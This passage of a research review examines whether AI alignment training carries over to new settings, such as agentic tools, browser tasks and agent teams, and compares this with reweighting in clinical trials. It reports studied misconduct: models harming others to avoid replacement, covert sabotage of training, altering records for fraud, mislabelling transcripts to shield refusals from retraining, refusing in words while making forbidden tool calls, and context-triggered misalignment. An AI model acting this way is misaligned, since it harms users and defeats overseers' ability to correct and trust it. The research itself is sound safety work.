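To test whether alignment is a single quantity that training can raise or lower, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. If one trait determined most of the scores, a model that did well on one evaluation should do well on the others. The average correlation between two evaluations was only 0.107, though this was above the range of −0.019 to 0.029 found when the scores were randomly shuffled.

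In the simplest model, each score combines a shared trait with something specific to that evaluation, in the same proportions for every evaluation. The correlation between any two evaluations then equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from the trait, which here would be about 11 per cent. Controlling for general ability lowered the average correlation to 0.063. Some evaluations were closely correlated, but two that both measure cheating on tasks were not.

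All 13 models came from one company and may differ little in their underlying character, which would hide a shared trait. The low correlation is also compatible with the training results, because it describes how finished models differ, whereas the experiments measured the effect of deliberately changing one. The added data rewarded 15 traits, so it could have improved many evaluations by several routes. But given these correlations, a model's good score on one alignment evaluation gives little reason to expect a good score on another chosen at random.

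### Documents that change what examples teach

Examples leave open why an action is right, a problem called underdetermination. One remedy is to explain the reason before giving the examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained base models on artificial documents discussing a model spec, which is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations that followed the spec.

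In one experiment, the fine-tuning examples expressed cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, that could reflect a liking for either affordable or American things. One model first trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to attachment to America. Both then trained on the same cheese examples. Afterwards, the first model tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly.

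Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as the published material allowed, using six models. They pointed out that documents praising America may make a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever it later learns about cheese. To separate the two effects, they calculated

interaction = (both − examples only) − (documents only − neither),

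where each term is the strength of the value after that training. It is the same quantity as d in the clinical model of effect modification. A positive result means that the documents do more when the cheese examples follow.

The experiment covered six models and two values, giving 12 results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The model with the largest effect for affordability showed no effect for America. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because each result came from a single training run. Even so, the cheese experiment is evidently less dependable than its first version suggested.

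The more practical experiment has held up better. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation that explained how fear of replacement can distort judgement and why good ends do not justify harmful means. After training on the documents, they fine-tuned two models on single-exchange chats. In the test, each model managed company email, where it came across information that it might be replaced and had the chance to prevent this by doing harm.

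| Training | Misbehaviour, Qwen 2.5 32B | Misbehaviour, Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor chats | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and chats | 5% | 7% |

So this training generalised from chat to agentic work, which Claude 4's had failed to do. Baines and colleagues measured the published models again and found nearly the same rates for the first model. For the second, the documents made less difference, with 10.7 per cent misbehaviour when they were included and 14.0 per cent for chats with reasoning alone. With enough of these chats, the second model's misbehaviour approached zero with or without the documents. The spec also dealt directly with the motive that the test would provoke, so this training, like Anthropic's advice dataset, covered the principle even though it excluded the setting.

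The wording of the spec also mattered. Some models trained on rules without explanations reinterpreted them to justify harm, and Qwen 2.5 did so in 20 per cent of cases. Explaining the values behind the rules reduced that rate to 2 per cent, while adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12 per cent.

### Stories that made no difference to agents

Two months before the cheese experiment appeared, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a disappointing result from training on documents. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of stories, articles and other texts about AIs that choose the aligned action. They trained a second copy on texts about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and left a third without this stage of training. All three then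 went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions similar to those the documents were based on, the copies ranked in the expected order. On chat evaluations, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad ones mostly scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On agentic tests, which offered chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding problems, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

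Surprisingly, stories about bad AIs could help. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may draw the model's attention to alignment failures, so that it learns good tendencies faster in later training. If so, developers should be wary of attributing any improvement to the moral of the stories. The researchers describe these results as early and remain hopeful about other kinds of document.

### When a few examples contradict the documents

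Baines and colleagues tested how much later training the effects of training documents can withstand, using an artificial setting in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. In one set of documents, such clerks follow a charter that ranks suitable crews by rules such as fewest voyages this year. In the other, they pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained each model on 190 million tokens from one set, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's first choice was also the cheapest crew.

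The researchers then tested cases where the two motives conflicted. The model trained on text about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, and the model trained on text about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the charter model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time. In chat, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

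This is less surprising than the small percentage suggests, because the 164 contrary examples were the only direct evidence about which motive was right. The other 98 per cent contained no information about it. A few informative examples can correct a model, as they did in CoinRun, or corrupt it. A developer can rarely be sure that a large dataset contains no bad examples, and the training data by definition has no good examples from an excluded situation to counter them.

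In the email test, training on the documents gave some resistance to bad chat data. Baines and colleagues replaced 2 per cent of the training chats for Qwen 2.5 with chats whose answers violated the spec. Misbehaviour rose from 6 to 31 per cent in the model trained on the documents, but was 65 per cent in the model that had not been. When 20 per cent of the chats had bad answers, the documents no longer kept misbehaviour below its original level.

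Another experiment comes closest to testing an excluded situation. The charter has seven rules that can decide a case. The documents covered all seven, but the fine-tuning examples required only five. Every model learned these five. For the other two, reading the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in the larger model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing a clerk applying them. In a parallel experiment with an invented programming language, models followed the rules missing from the examples less often after fine-tuning than before. Perhaps the models had learned from the examples that those rules did not apply.

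### Misconduct that waits for a familiar context

Emergent misalignment seemed to have simple fixes. Betley and colleagues mention work in which broad misconduct appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the examples were insecure code, and in which a little later training on good examples greatly reduced it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested such fixes with questions that resembled the original training data.

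The researchers first mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. They then added an instruction to write each answer as a Python text string, and the rate was 22.3 per cent with only 20 per cent insecure code in the mix. The answers were as extreme and varied as in the original experiments, so the misconduct was still broad once the context triggered it.

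Misalignment can also depend on a context unrelated to code. In another dataset, 20 per cent of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes for other dishes. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user bored on a road trip.

Later training on good conversations worked better. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o's rate was close to zero on the standard questions. With the Python instruction it was 0.41 per cent, about ten times as high but still a large improvement, so a developer would have good reason to use the method.

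A third remedy changes the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks legitimate. Dubiński and colleagues re-examined models trained to write insecure code for teaching purposes, which had seemed harmless in the original study. GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the questions also mentioned preparing a class, although GPT-4o showed almost no effect. A model given a legitimate reason in training may therefore still learn the bad behaviour, but show it mainly when prompts resemble those used in training.

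A tester who did not know the training data would have little chance of guessing some triggers. One set of models learned to answer as Hitler when given the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without an instruction they almost never claimed to be Hitler, but some did so again when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The misconduct was weaker when models trained on their own answers or on written reasoning, which is closer to how large developers work.

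Dubiński and colleagues propose that fine-tuning both shifts a model's general tendencies and ties other tendencies to particular contexts. The mitigations mainly remove the general shift, so their effect depends on how closely a situation resembles the bad training data. Good conduct could also become tied to particular contexts, as it did in Anthropic's model that behaved well in chat but badly when using tools.

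### Comparing the experiments

The results with documents and rewards differ in several respects at once:

| Content | Later training | Amount | Most distant test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health conversations graded for good traits | None | 5% of a reinforcement learning run | Cheating and deception outside health | 17 of 19 evaluations improved |
| Explanations of a spec about self-preservation | Chats that follow the spec | 41 million tokens | Email agent facing replacement | Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% |
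| Anthropic's constitution and stories about good AIs | General transcripts | Up to about 350 million tokens | Blackmail honeypot | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| Stories and articles about AIs making good choices | Maths, code and reasoning | 340 million tokens | Agentic tests of cheating and rule-breaking | No significant difference |

The amount of text is the weakest explanation. OpenAI's experiment, which had a null result, used eight times as many tokens as the successful spec experiment and about as many as Anthropic's documents contained. Baines and colleagues also varied the number of tokens from 1 million to 1 billion, in models of up to 110 billion parameters, and found that changing the mix of fine-tuning examples had more effect. But OpenAI lists insufficient data as a possible reason for its result, and nobody has repeated that experiment with more data.

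Later training is a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues found that documents and chats together had a much larger effect than either alone, and OpenAI's models never had any chats that taught good conduct. The training method also matters. When Baines and colleagues taught the clerk's task by imitation, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control, compared with 8 points when they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When they used reinforcement learning with written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew anyway. OpenAI's models also went through reinforcement learning, which may have weakened the documents' influence in a similar way.

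This cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's documents worked when only general transcripts followed them. Those transcripts may have taught some good conduct, or the documents may have been better. Anthropic's explained what one model should value and why, while OpenAI's described the choices of various fictional AIs. Content has mattered a great deal within single experiments, as the different rewards for the same conversations about health and other topics showed. But no published experiment has put both companies' documents through the same later training, so whether content explains their disagreement is untested. OpenAI's suggestion that the documents should come earlier, during pretraining, is also untested.

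The distance between the training data and the test is the explanation with the most direct support. In the same models, OpenAI's documents had a clear effect on similar multiple-choice questions, a confused one in chat and none when the models acted as agents. Models trained on insecure code also misbehaved more when the questions more closely resembled the training data. But training on health conversations improved conduct in coding, a distant topic. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that the two may be close in another sense, because answering honestly about a medical study and attempting an impossible task honestly both depend on a tendency not to deceive. That is plausible, but none of these experiments measured distance independently of the results. Without such a measure, developers can't tell that an excluded situation is too far from the training data until the model misbehaves in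 it.

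## Tests of finished models in settings unlike chat

Outsiders can look for such misbehaviour without access to a model's weights or training data. They give the finished model similar tasks in chat and in another setting, then compare its behaviour. Researchers have found large differences this way, including in models from 2026. Finding the cause is much harder because developers rarely disclose what their alignment data contains.

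### From chat to a web browser

In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 harmful tasks for models that control a web browser and paired each with a similar chat request. In one pair, the user asks in chat for an email that tricks someone into revealing personal information, and in the browser asks the model to write the email and send it to a given address. Most tasks ran on imitation websites to avoid harming anyone.

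GPT-4o attempted 12 per cent of the harmful tasks in chat and 74 per cent in the browser. The gap varied widely among the eight models tested. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 showed the smallest declines in safety, attempting 11 and 10 per cent of the browser tasks.

Kumar and colleagues checked whether long inputs or tools could explain the gap. They put about 25,000 tokens of web page code in front of the chat requests, which made little difference except to Gemini 1.5. They also gave the models dummy tools, and the models still refused about as reliably as in ordinary chat. Neither explains the gap alone, but the two together might, or working over several steps might.

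In some browser runs, the model wrote that it could not help and then carried on with the task. A monitor that looked only for refusals in the text would have counted these runs as safe.

### Refusing in words and acting through tools

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often models' words and actions disagree. They gave six models simulated tools in fields such as medicine and finance, then asked for data the models should not have accessed. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final answer 266 times, but in 211 of those runs it had also made a forbidden tool call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 per cent of refusals came with a forbidden call. Telling the models in the system prompt to check authorisation first lowered this share to between 1 and 31 per cent, depending on the model.

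Some of these cases are less hypocritical than they sound. Tool calls come before the final answer, so a model may look up data, notice that it is sensitive and decline to give it to the user, though the lookup itself was still forbidden.

Claude also seemed much safer than the other models overall. With a neutral system prompt, it made no forbidden call in 80 per cent of runs, against 21 to 33 per cent for the others. But in 74 per cent of runs it used no tools at all. Among the runs in which it did use them, the share without a forbidden call was therefore only

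(80 − 74) ÷ (100 − 74) = 23 per cent,

which is close to the other models' results. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage was mainly one of avoiding tools. That may be too harsh, since leaving the tools alone is often the right response to a harmful request. To distinguish good judgement from general reluctance, we also need to know how readily a model uses tools for harmless requests.

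Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) report both in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They tested five open-weight models on 384 harmful requests, each in a chat version and a version with tools. The last column below is calculated from their published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if it refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if it did not refuse in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
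| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe tool call if it had refused in chat, but the difference was small for Qwen. Command R's rates of unsafe calls were low partly because it used tools less often in general. It used them for only 40 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama.

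Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and is linked to refusal. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented 90 per cent of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13 to 34 per cent of the other models'. With the pattern restored, the models mostly stopped using tools instead of using them more safely. The weaker pattern therefore explains only part of the unsafe behaviour.

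The versions with tools also used different wording and named the tools, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the prompt. Both studies tested only single requests, so their results may not hold for long conversations. Cartagena and Teixeira's requests were all in English, so their results may not hold for other languages either.

### What answers to questionnaires can predict

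Many safety tests describe a scenario in a few lines and ask the model what is right or how it would act, without giving it anything to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that inferring a model's safety in use from such answers means assuming both that the answers match the model's behaviour as an agent and that its behaviour in the tested situations carries over to the other situations that matter.

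They compare this with a personality questionnaire, which measures extraversion only if people with high scores are more outgoing. For a model, they imagine a questionnaire in which it reads that a new version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then has to answer whether it would. An agent in that position would instead see lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about a software update, and would have to work out that the update meant its replacement.

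The argument gives good reasons to doubt the first assumption but does not show how wrong that assumption is. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. The results from Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model's answers in chat predict its actions only weakly. Testing agents directly avoids the first assumption but still depends on the second. For example, a browser test full of harmful requests is weak evidence of how a model will act when it finds a reason for blackmail in a mailbox.

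### When nobody asks for harm

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested situations without a harmful request. They asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals conflicted because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating a patient cost $4,000 while discharging one cost $500. A program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases.

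The researchers ran the task about 30 times for each model and arrangement. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight programmers, all running on the same model. The teams' programs caught fewer cases of sepsis than the single agents' programs. The difference was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two other models.

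More capable models did not consistently make worse teams on a second task, in which the models built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety, but Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's result on one task therefore did not reliably predict its result on another.

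Transcripts from the sepsis task suggest that teams were less safe because their agents were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents had a safety advantage of 24 points, which fell to 4 points when the researchers statistically controlled for whether any agent had done these three things. They call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

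The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. This worked without retraining, so the models already had much of the disposition they needed. Dividing the work had given each agent a reason to leave the problem to someone else, and developers also train models to keep to their assigned tasks.

Lynch and colleagues went looking for failures in four invented workplaces. In three of them, they ran each model 20 times:

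- **Sabotage.** The model works on an AI training experiment to which it has objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one. The other ten models never did so secretly, although most sometimes interfered openly.
- **Fraud.** A company founder wants to hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered records to help him in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.
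- **Whistleblowing.** The model believes that its company is misreporting a safety result. No model leaked confidential information in more than three runs, though some encouraged an employee to act instead.

These counts are too small to rank the models. The researchers also kept adjusting the scenarios until particular models failed, so the rates are not estimates of how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

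The fourth case allowed a more controlled experiment. Claude models had to label transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told in the prompt that this label would be used to train such refusals away, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74 per cent of 90 attempts. The figure fell to 3 per cent when the model was told instead that the wrong label would discourage refusals.

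This happened in a single exchange without tools, so an unfamiliar situation can cause misconduct even in a familiar format. The model seems to have been protecting conduct that safety training encourages. If so, its values carried over to the new situation, but it put them ahead of honest labelling. Training on more examples of ethical refusals might not fix that.

### When a model recognises the test

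Like the honeypots, all these tests can mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Clinical trials have a similar problem, since participants may take their pills more regularly when they know someone is counting them. This usually applies to both groups in a trial, so the comparison between them can stay fair even if both do better than ordinary patients. But a comparison of one model in two settings can be unfair if one setting looks more like a test than the other.

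If a model recognises a share s of its tests,

measured rate = s × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − s) × rate when it does not.

In an invented example, a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 41 per cent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 5.9 per cent. If a later version recognises 90 per cent, the measured rate falls to 1 per cent, although its behaviour in real use has not improved. Recognition on this scale is realistic, since Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

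Recognising a test can considerably change how a model behaves. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing the internal signs of this recognition raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0 to about 7 per cent. But recognising a test does not always make a model behave well. In 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs, compared with four of the other eight. Counting such remarks also underestimates how often models recognise tests, because Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5 often recognised them but did not always say so.

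This makes the encouraging results in recent system cards harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from use by the company's own staff. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models exceed their authority when a task is difficult or impossible, and reports that Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

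The fall from 48 per cent to zero is large, and recognition probably does not explain all of it. But six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also clarified which tests it had built after training and how its honeypot test related to that training. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 is more mixed. The model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and its internal activity indicated that it recognised those actions as wrong.

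### Whether a gap shows that training data was missing

A gap between settings could come from alignment data that excluded one of them, but also from a higher baseline rate, a harder task or a different way of measuring harm.

For GPT-4o's browser results, a higher baseline is an unlikely explanation. Suppose alignment training had reduced harmful attempts by the same proportion in both settings. The rates before training would then have had the same ratio as the rates after it, 12 to 74. Since the browser rate cannot have been above 100 per cent, the chat rate before training could have been at most

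100 × 12 ÷ 74 = 16 per cent.

If the training had worked as well in the browser as in chat, GPT-4o would have turned down at least 84 of the 100 harmful chat requests before it had any alignment training. That is hard to believe of a model that follows instructions, so the training almost certainly worked less well in the browser. We can't do the same calculation for the teams of agents. Teams of models without alignment training might also have built worse sepsis programs than single agents, and if so, we could infer little from the gap about how well the training carried over.

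The difficulty of browser tasks can make a model look either safer or less safe than it does in chat. A harder task gives the model more chances to fail at doing harm, but harm is also harder for it to recognise when it consists of many clicks that are each innocent. Kumar and colleagues also used different measures in the two settings. They judged text in chat, but in the browser they sometimes judged a sequence of actions or counted clicks. They acknowledge that their automated judge made errors in both directions, but think these were too few to affect the main result.

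Kumar and colleagues suspect that the alignment data excluded browser tasks. They also infer that developers had trained the models to refuse when tools were present, because the dummy tools did not weaken refusals. Both guesses are plausible, but both are inferred from the behaviour that the data is supposed to explain. Developers rarely disclose what their alignment data contained, though Anthropic has described Claude 4's.

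Good results are just as hard to interpret. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 refused most of the browser tasks that GPT-4o attempted, so the setting alone does not make a model comply. Their developers may have included agentic examples in the safety training, or training on chat may have been enough. Covering agentic settings in training would matter much more if the first explanation is right. Outside tests cannot distinguish the two unless developers also disclose which settings their alignment data covered.

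## Remedy one: reweighting the data that exists

A developer that knows what its alignment data contains can compare the data with real use and try to correct the difference. The easiest correction is to keep the same examples but change how much weight each one gets. Trial statisticians weight patients in this way to make a sample resemble the population that a drug is for. A developer can use the weights to correct an estimate of how often its model misbehaves, or use them in training to change the model itself. The mathematics is nearly the same, but the weights are much more dependable for correcting an estimate.

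### How statisticians weight a trial

The statistician starts with two lists, one of trial participants and one of people sampled from the target population, with the same characteristics recorded for both. After merging the lists, the statistician fits a model that predicts from these characteristics whether a person came from the trial. If π is the predicted probability, each participant gets the weight

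w = (1 − π) ÷ π,

which is the inverse of the odds of having come from the trial. Suppose the merged list has four people from the target for every participant among women under 30. Then π is 0.2, and each participant in that group counts as four people. The last step is to compare the treatment groups as usual, using the weighted participants.

Westreich, Edwards and colleagues (2017) derived these weights for applying a study sample's results to a target population. If the participants belong to the target population, the weight is instead 1 ÷ π, where π is now the chance that a member of that population enters the trial. Degtiar and Rose point out that either version lets researchers use one set of weights for every outcome the trial measured.

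### The ACTG 320 trial

In 2010, Stephen Cole and Elizabeth Stuart weighted data from an HIV trial, ACTG 320, to estimate how a new, highly active drug combination would affect the Americans who became infected in 2006. They knew the age, sex and race of that population from government estimates. In the trial, 577 American adults with HIV received the new combination and 579 received the standard one. Within a year, 33 people in the first group and 63 in the second had developed AIDS or died. In *Causal Inference in HIV/AIDS Research*, Buchanan (2014) describes each participant's weight as the overall probability of being in the trial divided by the probability for people with the same characteristics.

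Stuart (2016) gives the results as hazard ratios in *Generalizing experimental study results to target populations*. A hazard ratio of 0.51 means that patients on the new drugs developed AIDS or died at 51 per cent of the rate in the comparison group.

| Characteristics used for weighting | Hazard ratio | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.77 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.39 to 1.17 |
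| Sex | 0.53 | 0.34 to 0.82 |
| Race | 0.46 | 0.29 to 0.72 |
| Age, sex and race | 0.57 | 0.33 to 1.00 |

With all three characteristics in the weights, the estimated reduction fell from 49 to 43 per cent, and the interval just reached 1, the value that indicates no effect. Judging by the width of the intervals, the weighted trial provided about as much information as an unweighted trial with 58 per cent as many patients.

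Weighting by age changed the estimate most. People under 30 were under-represented in the trial, and the new drugs seemed to harm them, so giving them more weight made the treatment look worse. That apparent harm could be due to chance, since the whole trial had only 96 cases of AIDS or death, and weighting magnifies whatever happened to the few young people who took part. Weighting by race had the opposite effect, because black patients were also under-represented but seemed to benefit more. A partial correction can therefore be worse than none, as when weighting by race alone moved the estimate further from the fully weighted one.

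Weights also cannot correct for a characteristic that nobody recorded. *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials using Inverse Probability of Sampling Weights* (Buchanan, Hudgens and colleagues, 2018) simulated trials of about 1,000 people from a population of a million. Two characteristics affected both who took part and how well the treatment worked, but the weights accounted for only one. Weighting then removed only about half of the error, and the confidence intervals contained the true effect less often than they should have. The fraction depends on the simulation, in which both characteristics mattered to a similar degree. Real data can show the same problem. When Hanlon and colleagues adjusted for patients' other illnesses, a gap in serious adverse events usually remained.

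Reweighting can increase an estimated effect as well as shrink it. *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention* reweighted data from a trial of 29,130 people in Zambia and South Africa to match 5,076 people from population surveys. The weights accounted for characteristics such as age, sex, schooling and work, and for behaviour linked to HIV risk, such as number of sexual partners. In one of the trial's two intervention groups, weighting increased the estimated reduction in new infections between the first and third years from 0.66 to 1.18 percentage points, though the intervals for both estimates included zero. Over the full three years, the weighted estimate was a reduction of 1.86 points, with an interval from 0.09 to 3.80.

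### Weighting the worked dataset

The same method works on the invented dataset of 9,000 plain chats and 1,000 chats with tools. Plain chat makes up 50 per cent of use and chat with tools 30 per cent, so they account for 62.5 and 37.5 per cent of the use that the data covers. Dividing these shares by their shares of the data gives the weights:

plain chat: 0.625 ÷ 0.9 = 0.69

chat with tools: 0.375 ÷ 0.1 = 3.75

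These weights are inverse odds. If the developer merged its 10,000 examples with 10,000 records of covered use, the merged list would have 3,750 records of tool use and 1,000 examples with tools, a ratio of 3.75 to 1.

Suppose the developer has one test result for each example. After training, the model misbehaved in 1 per cent of plain chats and 4 per cent of chats with tools. The unweighted average is 1.3 per cent, and the weighted one is

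0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 4 = 2.1 per cent.

The correction costs precision, because the estimate now relies heavily on the 1,000 results with tools. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted results that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w².

The effective sample size here is about 5,430, down from 10,000. The formula assumes that results vary equally in both kinds of chat. They vary more in chats with tools, where misbehaviour is more common, so the true figure is somewhat lower. The 95 per cent interval for the weighted rate runs from about 1.7 to 2.6 per cent.

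With fewer examples, the loss becomes severe. If only 10 of the 10,000 results came from chats with tools, each of those 10 would get a weight of 375 and the effective sample size would be 71. Buchanan likewise warns that weighting performs poorly when the chance of selection is small. A common response is to cap the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but also changes the population it describes. In the original dataset, a cap of 2 would raise the effective sample size to about 8,160, but the cap alone would also lower the estimated rate to 1.7 per cent.

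Autonomous tasks get no weight because there are no results for them. The 2.1 per cent rate therefore applies to only 80 per cent of use, and the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.7 to 21.7 per cent.

Developers may also be unsure of the deployment mix. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* deals with a similar problem in medicine, where investigators have data on a characteristic for the trial but not for the target population. They can repeat the calculation for a range of plausible values. If chats with tools make up between 20 and 50 per cent of covered use, the weighted rate lies between 1.6 and 2.5 per cent, so even a rough estimate of the mix is useful.

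Stuart describes a "placebo check" for detecting missing characteristics. After weighting, the trial's comparison group should do about as well as untreated people in the target population. If it does not, the two groups may differ in some way that the weights leave out. A developer can run this check with the model as it was before alignment training. In the worked dataset, that model's weighted rate of misbehaviour is 13.75 per cent. If it misbehaved in 25 per cent of a sample of real requests of the same two kinds, the developer would know that the real requests differ from those in the dataset, perhaps because real chats with tools are riskier. Passing the check would be weaker evidence than failing it, because the check doesn't test whether training works equally well on the dataset and real requests.

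### Weighting the training itself

A weighted estimate leaves the model unchanged, but a developer can change the model by multiplying each example's loss, the number that training tries to reduce, by the example's weight. The loss on a chat with tools is then multiplied by 3.75, and the loss on a plain chat by 0.69. This clearly affects a simple model that cannot fit all its data. For example, a straight line fitted to points on a curve moves towards the heavier points. A large network may be able to fit every point, in which case it can fit the heavier points without fitting the others less well.

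Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in 10,000 photographs, weighting one animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks labelled as dogs early in training, but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. The researchers also took a majority vote of nine networks for each weighting. The votes for different weightings agreed on 82 per cent of test pictures on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78 per cent.

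A short calculation shows why. Once a network classifies an example correctly by some margin m, its loss is roughly e^(−sm), where s is the overall scale of the network's outputs. Training can keep reducing the loss by increasing s. Multiplying the loss by a weight w gives

w × e^(−sm) = e^(−(sm − ln w)).

A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to subtracting 5.5 from sm. That matters when s is small but becomes negligible as s grows. The boundary between cats and dogs eventually depends on where the closest examples lie, and hardly at all on their weights. Byrd and Lipton took this idea from proofs about simpler, linear networks. Xu, Ye and Ruan later developed a formal explanation for deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

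Penalising large network parameters keeps s from growing and restores some of the weights' effect. But how much it restores depends on the strength of the penalty, which developers usually choose for other reasons. Leaving out examples worked better. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the training pictures of one animal, the networks labelled more test pictures as the other, and weighting the loss did not undo this. To get the deployment mix by leaving out examples, the developer in the worked example would keep all 1,000 chats with tools and only 1,667 plain chats, discarding more than 7,000.

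Weights may still be useful for language models despite these results. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise sentences with the same meaning. Developers typically fine-tuned BERT for three or four passes over the data, but with extreme weights the model's behaviour took more than 100 passes to settle. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) concludes that weights can affect how well a network generalises when training stops after a finite number of steps. A developer that makes only a few passes over its alignment data may therefore get much of the intended effect, though it would have to test this on its own model.

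Even when weights influence training, they cannot distinguish between policies that fit every example perfectly. If "avoid causing harm" and "avoid writing harmful replies" both do so, both have a loss of zero under any weighting. Weights can help when a few examples distinguish the two policies. By Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, a wrong goal can survive if such examples are rarer than the margin by which training falls short of the optimum. With a margin of 2 per cent, if the share of such examples rose from 1 to 3 per cent, the theorem would no longer guarantee that a policy that fails in all of them can survive.

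### Training for the worst group

Weights based on deployment shares require the developer to know those shares. Group-robust training avoids this by preparing for an unfavourable mix. Sagawa and colleagues introduced it for neural networks in 2020, and Ramesh and colleagues applied it to preference training in 2024. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, write the objective as

min over θ of max over ω of Σ ω(g) × L(g, θ),

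where θ stands for the model's parameters, L(g, θ) is the average loss in group g and ω(g) is the group's weight. Ordinary training fixes each weight at the group's share of the data. In group-robust training, the weight moves towards whichever group has the highest loss, so the model gets the most practice where it does worst.

Giving more weight to high-loss groups can go wrong if a group's loss is high for a bad reason, such as careless ratings, because training will then concentrate on fitting those ratings. It also helps little if the network already fits every example, since the loss is then close to zero in all groups.

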